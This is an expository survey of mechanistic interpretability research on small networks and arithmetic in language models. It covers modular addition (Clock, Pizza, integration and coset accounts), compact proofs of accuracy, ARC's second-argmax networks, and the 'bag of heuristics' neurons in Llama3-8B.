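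To compare many networks, "The Clock and the Pizza" measures how little the score of the right answer depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and should be high for the Clock. It was 0.85 for the example network with ordinary attention and 0.17 for the one with fixed attention. When attention was partly fixed, networks of a given width switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, using each on different circles.

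These results showed that two networks could have the same training data and perfect accuracy but different mechanisms, so an explanation of one might not apply to the other. That alone doesn't make either network's description long, since stating which of two short programs a network uses takes one bit. A more serious problem is that only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, stored the numbers on circles. The cut-off was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used nearly circular arrangements. But others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out those networks' algorithms.

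### The MLP as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues ran all 3,481 pairs through the MLP and confirmed from its outputs that it doubles the angle. Their description was in effect a table of those outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied how the neurons produce them. They trained their own fixed-attention networks to add modulo 59 and rewrote each neuron's weights as waves, each with a frequency and a phase, which is how far the wave is shifted along.

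Written this way, the weights show a pattern. Most neurons read from and write to a single frequency. If a neuron reads a wave with phase $\phi$, the wave it writes has a phase of almost exactly $2\phi$, and the phases of the different neurons are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Apart from the factor that depends on $a-b$, a neuron with phase $\phi_i$ adds to the score of $c$ an amount proportional to

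$$\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi_i\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi_i)$$

where $k$ now includes the factor $2\pi/59$.

Numerical integration is a way of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as one rectangle, with its height given by this expression and its width by the size of the neuron's weights. With more and more neurons the total approaches an integral that has an exact solution:

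$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The equation works because cutting off the negative half of a wave creates a component with twice the frequency, and the second cosine picks out that component. The doubled angle appears only in the sum over neurons, so studying the neurons one at a time had produced a long list of formulas but no explanation.

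Yip and colleagues tested the idea with compact proofs, which must take less computation than running every input. Checking the MLP by brute force takes about 3,481 × 512 × 128, or 228 million, multiplications. They instead used the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the curve. This bounds the error for all inputs at once in time proportional to the number of weights, which reduces the work by a factor of roughly 3,000, ignoring constant factors.

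The guarantee is loose: for the four frequencies in the main network, it limits the error to between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the true error is between 3% and 5%. A limit below 100% is still informative, but most of the network's precision remains unproved. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to the uneven spacing of the rectangles. Errors where the rectangles are too dense partly cancel errors where the neighboring rectangles are too sparse, and the team found no efficient way to calculate by how much.

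The saving in description length is also large. The weights that connect the 59 numbers to the neurons, and the neurons to the 59 answers, amount to 60,416 numbers, or about 970,000 bits at 16 bits each. Giving each neuron a frequency, a phase and a width takes about 17,000 bits. If an error of a few percent is acceptable, the integral and a choice of four frequencies are enough, and the choice takes 15 bits. (These are rough estimates, and they leave out smaller components of the weights.)

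Those smaller components turned out to matter. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the main network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 98%, although the network had fixed attention and should have matched the Pizza. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(k(a-b))\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

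When $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other, the Pizza's first factor is 0 and $-\cos(k(a-b))$ is 1, so the extra term favours the right answer exactly where the Pizza fails. The part of the computation that the Pizza explanation left out therefore also had a short description.

The explanation fits most of the other networks Yip and colleagues trained. Of 151 networks with different random starting weights, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and the researchers calculated error limits only for those. In these 100 networks, the true errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

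Two mathematical results help explain why the MLP looked so complicated. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) shows that two neurons are enough for modular addition if they compute a sine instead of a ReLU. A ReLU network has to approximate the wrap-around with straight pieces, and it needs more of them as the number of terms in the sum grows. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if a ReLU network's neurons have random phases, with each output phase equal to the sum of the two input phases, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The MLP needs hundreds of neurons because it has ReLUs instead of sines, and a description that may use "sine" and "integrate" doesn't have to list them.

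### Whether Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 or one of ten others. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. A set of numbers with the same remainder is called a coset.

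The exact theorem can't explain networks that add modulo 59, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets. A neuron of frequency $f$ has a step size $d$, chosen so that $f \times d$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by the modulus (if the two share a factor, the definition divides it out first). An approximate coset is the set of numbers reached from some $c$ by a few such steps in either direction:

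$$\{c - k_1 d,\ \ldots,\ c - d,\ c,\ c + d,\ \ldots,\ c + k_2 d\}$$

For example, if the modulus is 59 and the frequency is 6, the step size is 10, because 6 × 10 is one more than 59. Around 0, the approximate coset contains 39, 49, 0, 10 and 20. A wave of frequency 6 has nearly the same height at all these numbers, so a neuron that follows the wave can detect that the answer is probably in this set, but not which member it is. A neuron of another frequency responds to a different set, and the right answer is the number with the most support from all the neurons together.

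A few frequencies are provably enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With a modulus of 59 and five frequencies chosen at random, there is at least a 90% chance that the right answer scores at least 0.5 higher than every wrong one, where the maximum score is 5. Doubling the modulus raises the number of frequencies required by only about 0.5.

McCracken and colleagues tested the theory on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, using prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. Over a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy, though the deeper layers of transformers needed additional terms. With the composite modulus 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. It remains unexplained why a one-layer MLP without learned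 vectors for its input numbers uses every possible frequency, while adding a layer or learned vectors reduces this to a handful.

One weakness of the theory is that it rules out little. An unbroken stretch of the reordered circle, of any length, counts as an approximate coset, and a wave is positive on exactly such a stretch. Showing that neurons follow waves of a single frequency is therefore nearly enough to show that they respond to approximate cosets. Most of the experiments thus show that the neurons follow waves, which earlier studies had found in narrower settings. The theory also doesn't specify how a network computes its intermediate values. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The algorithm briefly describes what the whole family of networks has in common, but predicting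 the effect of patching a particular neuron still requires something like the integral.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They prove that if neurons follow simple waves, and the phases for $a$ and $b$ have the same distribution, the values entering the MLP can form only two shapes. They form the Pizza's disc if each neuron's two phases are equal, and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) if the phases are independent. Neither is the circle that the Clock requires. They also downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, and found the disc in both. Finally, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs, and found that the phases had very similar distributions in networks with ordinary attention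 and networks with fixed attention.

The distributions are similar but not identical, and their own tables show statistically significant differences between the two designs. One measure that Zhong and colleagues proposed still separates the groups quite strongly, though it doesn't separate every individual network. They also note that with ordinary attention, some neurons already receive the combined wave that the Clock predicts, so attention does part of the multiplication. The best-supported conclusion is that the two designs are more similar than their names suggest, and that ReLU neurons perform most of the non-linear computation in both.

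Nanda and colleagues fitted quadratic formulas to neurons after the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted simple waves before it. A ReLU turns simple waves into more complicated ones, so the later result doesn't refute the earlier formulas. The Clock formula also still describes the network's scores, though the later work changed the account of the steps between the inputs and those scores.

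### Networks trained on other group operations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two members and can always be undone. Shuffles of a pack of cards also form a group, because one shuffle followed by another is itself a shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks trained on any group use a generalised Clock. In their account, the network turns each member into a matrix, multiplies the matrices for $a$ and $b$, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure reduces to the Clock.

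In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained to combine permutations, or shuffles, and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in one trivial case. They concluded that the networks use cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move the top card to third place. According to them, most of the evidence for the matrix account fits cosets equally well, and some of it fits only cosets. A description can therefore pass many faithfulness tests and still be wrong about the mechanism.

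Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, offer a third account and support it by using it to efficiently prove a minimum level of performance. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the approximate-coset account will cover every group, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations. The matrix account is still in use, and *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) takes it as the starting point for operations that can't always be undone. Researchers haven't settled on a unified explanation.

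### Why the success may not carry over

The MLP in these networks seemed to resist short description because the vocabulary used to describe it was too narrow. The best available description was a table or a long list of fitted formulas until someone proposed "integrate" as a primitive, which allowed one equation to replace most of the list. Anyone who had concluded in 2023 that the layer had no short description would have been wrong. This is only one layer on one task, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

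The researchers also had an unusual advantage because mathematicians worked out the algebra of modular addition long ago. Modular addition repeats, and waves are the natural way to describe anything that repeats, so the obvious first step was to look for frequencies in the weights, and the researchers found them. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows the equivalent first step. A modular adder also has few enough inputs that researchers can check an explanation against the network on every one.

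Training also favoured a compact solution, because the networks had only one task and weight decay penalised memorising the table. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use more and larger circuits for harder tasks, and that even their small network took a great deal of manual work to analyse. Beckmann and Queloz argue that compact circuits in language models exist alongside simpler heuristics. So although some researchers have found a Clock-like mechanism in a language model, it may not account for all of the model's arithmetic.

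Even for modular addition, the clearest explanations cover only selected networks. Yip and colleagues set aside a third of their networks before calculating error bounds, and Zhong and colleagues set aside nearly two thirds of their one-layer networks because those networks didn't arrange the numbers on circles. The excluded networks learned the same task from the same kind of training, but it is unknown whether their algorithms are as short as those of the networks that were kept.

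## Small networks that still lack a complete explanation

Finding the largest or second-largest number in a list is even easier to program than modular addition, but researchers have struggled to completely explain small networks that do it. Whether an explanation is complete depends on the standard. Under the standards two groups have proposed, someone who understands a network should be able to work out how often it is right without running it on many inputs.

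### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of a network into a proof of a lower bound on its accuracy. The proof consists of a calculation that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and an argument that, for any weights, this number is at most the true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so they measure a proof's length by counting the calculation's arithmetic operations. They measure the bound's tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy.

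Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is extremely long. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% needs no calculation. A good explanation of the network allows a much shorter proof than the exhaustive one, without loosening the bound much.

The proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, which amounts to ablating those parts with the most damaging values possible instead of zeros or averages. This makes it a stricter test than the faithfulness scores for circuits, and the result doesn't depend on which example sentences a researcher picks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method can evaluate any step-by-step causal explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

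### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network is a transformer with a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

All 151 networks use the same mechanism. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 50 gets about 12 times as much as 48. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to the attention they get, so the network usually outputs the largest. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this affects the answer only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in fewer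 than one list in 5,000.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows six of them, with guarantees averaged over the 151 networks. The last column gives the unexplained dimensionality, their term for how many numbers someone would still have to read off the network to describe its behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions hold.

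| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check only lists with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also group numbers well below the largest | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |
| Also simplify the direct path | 61.0% | 2 million | 8,000 |
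| Simplify the attention scores, with a cheaper limit on the error | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

The second strategy avoids running the network on most of the 16.8 million possible lists. This works because attention takes a weighted average, so if neither of two smaller numbers can cause a wrong answer by itself, a mixture of them can't either. To cover the list 12, 50, 7, 30, for example, the proof checks simpler lists such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. This cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

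The remaining strategies rely on more of the mechanism. Because large numbers get much more attention, the proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume that the most harmful member is present. It can also replace the table of attention scores with a much simpler one, because the score depends almost entirely on a single direction, the size of the number attended to, which is about 620 times stronger than the next.

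Each shortcut loosens the bound by an amount that depends on how carefully the proof handles the worst cases. Suppose one part of a calculation equals $y$ and another equals $-y$, with $y$ between −10 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives a lower bound of −20. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking worst cases. Without that step, the guarantee in the third row would fall from 70.2% to 34.9%.

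The guarantee also depends on how accurately the explanation describes the particular network. In networks whose attention scores more closely followed a single direction, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds. This supports using compact proofs to measure how good an explanation is, though the trend was clear for only some strategies.

Even the fullest explanation in the table leaves 4,096 entries to read off the network. These entries make up the copying table, which records how strongly each of the 64 numbers promotes each of the 64 answers. The copying table is close to the obvious one, in which every number promotes itself most, but the network has to fit 64 numbers into 32 dimensions. Gross and colleagues don't know how it does this, so they could not shorten the copying table, and every proof works out the whole of it.

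### Compounding structureless errors

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (grids of weights). Each matrix is close to a simple one, with small differences that follow no visible pattern. These differences barely change the scores. To avoid multiplying out the matrices, Gross and colleagues tried replacing each one with its simple version and assuming that the four sets of differences combine in the worst possible way. But the resulting upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

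A rough calculation shows why. Each entry in a product of two such matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times as large as one term. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign and the sum is 32 times as large as one term. After three multiplications, the worst case is about 180 times the typical one, and larger networks have many more multiplications.

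Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors. They speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. The error bounds for the integration account of modular addition were loose for a similar reason.

This is evidence of a limit on short proofs, which is different from a limit on short programs. "Attend to larger numbers and copy them" is a short program, and it gives the same answer as these networks on 99.9% of lists. The claim that the remaining differences behave like random noise is also short and may well be true, but a proof cannot use it without checking it, and the only known way to check it is to multiply out the matrices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that getting informative guarantees for much larger models, where the noise is worse, is an open problem.

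Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded their project, bases its own standard on such estimates.

### Explanation as an estimate of accuracy

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on four kinds of simple algorithmic task. Some are transformers and others are recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of internal numbers after each. ARC chose the networks as test cases for people who hope to understand language models completely. It argues that the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding small ones.

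For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, deduced from its weights without generalising from examples. For a network that chooses among ten positions, a very crude mechanistic estimate is 10%, the accuracy of a random guess. ARC judges better estimates in two ways.

The more practical test compares a mechanistic estimate with sampling. Suppose a network is right 95.3% of the time. Running it on 1,000 random lists gives an estimate of that accuracy that is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. Since one estimate could be close by luck, the method has to do well on average over many similar networks, such as copies with noise added to their weights.

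The more demanding test uses surprise accounting. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. Nobody can measure that number exactly, but it cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

### Networks that find the second-largest number

ARC has spent longest on recurrent networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a list. Such a network starts with all its neurons at zero and reads the numbers $x_0, x_1, \ldots$ in turn:

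$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of neuron values after the network has read $t$ numbers, $W^{hi}$ holds the weights from the input to the neurons, and $W^{hh}$ holds those between neurons. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the neuron values into a score for each position.

| Neurons | List length | Weights | Accuracy | State of ARC's explanation |
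|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | incomplete |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the smallest network led to a handmade version that is always correct. Its neurons end up holding $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. For the list 3, 5, these values are 2 and 0, so position 0 gets the higher score. For the list 5, 3, they are 0 and 2, so position 1 gets the higher score.

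The trained network does almost the same. The difference between its two scores is $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four regions, knowing which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger is enough to show that the network is right. In the other two, its accuracy depends on how close $a_0$ and $a_1$ are to being equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,048. ARC deduced from this an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate. Finding that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

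The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size, accounts for 14 of these bits. Comparing $a_0$ with $a_1$ in four regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add the remaining 22. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that produced the network, since training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal.

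Going through the regions one by one is brute force, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-weight network, ARC shortened the work by treating parts that are nearly mirror images as if they were identical. The resulting estimates roughly matched those from sampling. ARC is less sure that its understanding of this network is complete.

With 16 neurons and ten steps there are too many regions, so ARC looked for meaningful quantities in the neurons of the 432-weight network. Neuron 2 approximately holds the largest number seen before the latest one, or zero if all were negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. If the list begins 1, 4, neuron 2 holds 1 and neuron 4 holds 3. If the next number is 2, neuron 2 adds these values to get 4, and neuron 4 drops to 0 because 2 is less than 4.

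Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on these two. Neuron 7 compares the latest number with the largest so far, while neurons 6 and 1 make the same comparison with one earlier number left out. Leaving a number out helps with this task because the maximum of the remaining numbers is the second-largest value if the omitted number was the largest, and is unchanged otherwise. ARC built a network by hand that calculates the maximum with each of the ten positions left out in turn, and it reached 99% accuracy.

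However, the handmade network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained network can't be a direct copy of it. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, and ARC has not matched them to anything in the handmade version. The descriptions of the first five neurons are also approximate, and the errors become more serious for the later ones. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It would consider an estimate that matched sampling a major breakthrough, and has posed the problem as a public challenge.

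The size at which explanations stop is known less precisely than it appears from the table. ARC reports no serious attempt to explain any network with between 32 and 432 weights, so the limit of its current methods could be anywhere in that range.

### Replies to the challenge and later work

Two readers of ARC's forum post tried to interpret the 432-weight network. One found that the values of four neurons, measured before the ReLU and without the latest input, closely follow a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The formula explains 99% of the variance in those values. However, the reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce it, had not examined most of the other neurons, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

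Martin Keane explained more of the network. He found that ablating almost any neuron badly damages accuracy, so no small part of the network does the task by itself. He also found that the neuron values trace a spiral as the network reads the list. The angle along the spiral records how much time has passed, and the output weights convert the angle into a position. A correction about a quarter the size of the main pattern separates lists where the largest number comes first from lists where the second-largest does.

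Another commenter asked whether Keane could use this account to estimate the network's accuracy, and noted that he would have to deduce its correlations from the weights instead of observing them. In response, Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step and combined the steps into one linear formula for each pair of positions. He wasn't sure this was what ARC had asked for, and he didn't report an accuracy estimate.

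The account doesn't yet meet the standard, partly because it describes a simplified case. Keane's formula uses only the largest and second-largest numbers. He found that the network is always right when the other eight are set to zero, so an analysis of that case predicts 100% accuracy instead of 95.3%. The errors in the remaining 4.7% of cases must come from the influence of the other eight numbers.

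ARC has since made progress on different problems. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives a method for estimating an MLP's average output without running it. For wide networks with random weights, the method is more accurate than sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, also with random instances. These results show that an algorithm can handle noise well when the kind of noise is known in advance. A trained network mixes noise with learned structure, and ARC says it still needs tools for finding that structure. One idea is to find a structured recipe for generating weights, such that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that such a recipe would amount to a compressed description of the weights.

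### Whether the unexplained networks lack short descriptions

As with GPT-J's addition, a one-line program for the task doesn't describe the network. The 432-weight network gets about one list in 21 wrong, so "find the second-largest number" doesn't match all its answers, let alone describe its steps. It was trained on random numbers, so Lillicrap and Kording's argument about stored facts doesn't apply.

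But a network could meet the standard in ARC's *Competing with sampling* without having a short description. The paper allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it. A network with a short description could also fail, because the average output of a short program can be hard to calculate. For example, a logical formula with 50 variables can fit on a few lines, yet there may be no better way to estimate how often it is true than to try random values.

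A solution to Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), a public puzzle about two small transformers that find the largest number in a list, needs only a clear walk-through of the algorithm with supporting plots. By this looser standard, the account of attention and copying in Gross and colleagues' networks might well count as a full solution, although the shortest proofs based on it guarantee less than a third of the networks' accuracy.

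The 432-weight network can be described briefly by listing its weights, which at 16 bits each take up 6,912 bits, about as much as 860 characters of plain text. A reader could have this whole description in one paragraph and still not understand the network, so a short description isn't enough by itself. To support the no-short-program reading, someone would have to show that no much shorter or more readable description of the same steps exists. No one has tried to show this, even for a restricted set of primitives.

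An earlier challenge shows how easily a function that is hard to find can be mistaken for one that doesn't exist. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* recounts how Stephen Casper trained a transformer on labels from a secret function and asked others to recover the function. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn did not find it, but they argued convincingly that finding it wasn't tractable, and Casper marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk. The function did exist, since Casper had used it to make the labels, but the network may not have learned it in that form.

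The second-argmax network may lack a complete explanation partly because few people have worked on it. Several groups took about two years to explain modular addition, even with the algebra known in advance, whereas only one organisation has studied the second-argmax network at length, with some further contributions in forum replies. Keane's spiral is a reason to keep looking, because ARC's description uses only maxima and differences, and adding rotation accounts for behaviour that these primitives left unexplained.

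## Neuron-level studies of arithmetic in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models released between 2021 and 2024 complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", thousands of simple rules that each slightly favour some answers over others, rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table. The finding seems to support the view that network computations can resist short symbolic description, even when the task is arithmetic.

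### The arithmetic circuit

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. Most of the analysis concerns Llama3-8B, which represents any whole number below 1,000 as a single token. The prompts used operands from 0 to 300 and the four basic operations, with division rounded down. They looked for the circuit using only prompts that the model completed correctly.

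They looked for the components that matter by running the model on "226 − 68 =" and patching in values from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A component scored highly if the patch made 158 less likely or 38 more likely. Very few attention heads scored highly. Six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads serve all four operations, and they copy the first operand, the operation sign and the second operand to the last position. The MLPs in the second half of the network then compute the answer there. Simple classifiers could read the answer from the residual stream only at that position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

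This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 when every other component was set to its average. Keeping only 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, was enough for high faithfulness. The important neurons differ between operations, so Nikankin and colleagues analysed a separate set of 3,200 for each.

### Heuristic types

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each neuron fires for every pair of operands. Many of the plots showed stripes, bands or grids that a person can describe in words, and the researchers used these patterns to draw up a list of rule types.

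| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | the result is divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | the digits of an operand or the result fit a template | the second operand ends in 8 |
| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | 68 − 68 |
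| Multi-result (division only) | the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | the result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in the first layer fires for numbers above 100 and should respond to 226, while another fires for numbers that end in 8 and should respond to 68. After attention heads copy this information to the last position, a neuron in layer 16 detects that the second operand ends in 8. The answers whose logits it raises most (369, 271 and 761, for example) have no obvious connection with this rule, so the neuron probably supplies information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues call such a rule an indirect heuristic. A neuron in layer 24 implements a direct heuristic, because it fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the answers in that interval.

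A few rules together can identify 158, though no single rule does. The range rule leaves 31 candidates. A rule for results ending in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for results that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 would then leave only 158. The model combines rules by addition rather than by eliminating candidates one by one. Each active neuron adds a little to the logits of the answers it promotes, and 158 gets the largest total.

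Some of the rules are not usually taught in school. In multiplication, for example, a neuron in layer 30 fires when either operand is a multiple of 13, and the answers it boosts most, such as 585 and 936, are all multiples of 13.

### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic test to label the neurons. Suppose a rule applies to $k$ of the possible prompts. The test ranks all prompts by how strongly the neuron fires and takes the top $k$. For a direct heuristic, it first multiplies the neuron's activity by how much the neuron raises the correct answer. The score is the overlap between the two lists:

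$$\text{score} = \frac{|\text{prompts the rule covers} \cap \text{top } k \text{ prompts for the neuron}|}{k}$$

A neuron gets each label for which its score is at least 0.6, so it can have several. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation implement at least one rule.

A score of 0.6 is stronger evidence of a match for some rules than for others. About 9% of the subtraction prompts have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to that rule would score about 0.09. But half of all prompts have an even first operand, so an unrelated neuron would score 0.5 on that rule. Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to check against, so they chose the threshold by estimating the false matches by hand. The 91% therefore includes neurons that follow their rule closely and others that follow it only loosely.

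### Removing the heuristic neurons

If the labels are right, removing all the neurons labeled with a rule should mainly harm accuracy on prompts that fit the rule. Nikankin and colleagues tested this for each rule on 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that didn't, all of which the model normally completes correctly. Setting a rule's neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on the other prompts fell less.

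The model still answered most prompts correctly after Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one rule. They attribute this partly to the number of other rules that favour the same answer, and partly to neurons that fail to fire on some of the prompts their rule covers. So in a second experiment they listed the rules that apply to each prompt, removed the neurons that best match those rules, and checked whether the answer changed. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply to the prompt.

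The second experiment is good evidence that the labels are informative, because the comparison neurons were also important to arithmetic and differed only in their labels. But both experiments remove real neurons, and neither tests whether the model still gives the right answers when rules replace the neurons. The faithfulness of 0.96 was also measured on the real components, not on the list of rules.

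### Wrong answers and training

Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right in this range of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect prompts and found that the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons together raised the right answer slightly less. A list of rules without their strengths would therefore not predict which sums the model gets wrong.

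Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, report similar evidence from three Llama 3 models released in 2024. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of multiplications written in symbols, 97% of those written as Python code and 65% of those written as word problems. Much the same neurons matter in all three formats. When the model got an addition or subtraction right in another format but wrong in symbols, the researchers copied the values of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the failures. This high rate is partly expected, because these neurons produce the answer and copying their values comes close to copying the answer itself. The result still shows that the neurons needed for the right answer were present in the failed runs but had the wrong values.

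To see how the rules develop, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. The final rules appeared gradually, starting from the earliest copy analysed (step 23,000 of 143,000), in contrast to the sudden improvement in the small modular-addition networks. In the intermediate copies, neurons that kept the same rule to the end accounted for 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the team found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. However, the finished Pythia model answers only 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions correctly. The results explain how a weak model gets its few right answers, and a better model might have developed differently.

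### The length of the description

The list of rules is long, and a rough calculation shows how long. For addition, the intervals, remainders and digit templates that Nikankin and colleagues tried give between about 3,000 and 5,000 possible labels, so it takes about 12 bits to pick one. Another 3 bits can record the neuron's strength on an eight-point scale. At one label per neuron, 3,200 neurons take 48,000 bits. (These assumptions and the figures below are this text's own.)

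| Description of adding two numbers from 0 to 300 | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Table of all 90,601 sums | 836,000 bits |
| Labels and strengths of 3,200 neurons | 48,000 bits |
| Column addition with a table of digit sums | 425 bits and a few instructions |

The bag of heuristics is about 17 times shorter than the full table and about 100 times longer than the school method. This is consistent with the conclusion that the models' method lies between memorisation and an algorithm.

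The bag of heuristics has no advantage as a description of the model's answers. "a + b", with a list of the 3% of sums that Llama3-8B gets wrong and its answers to them, is exact and takes about 43,000 bits even if the errors have no pattern. The reason to prefer the bag is that it describes the steps inside the network. But a description of those steps must also state which neurons have which labels, and picking 200 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer adds about 24,000 bits to the bag's 48,000.

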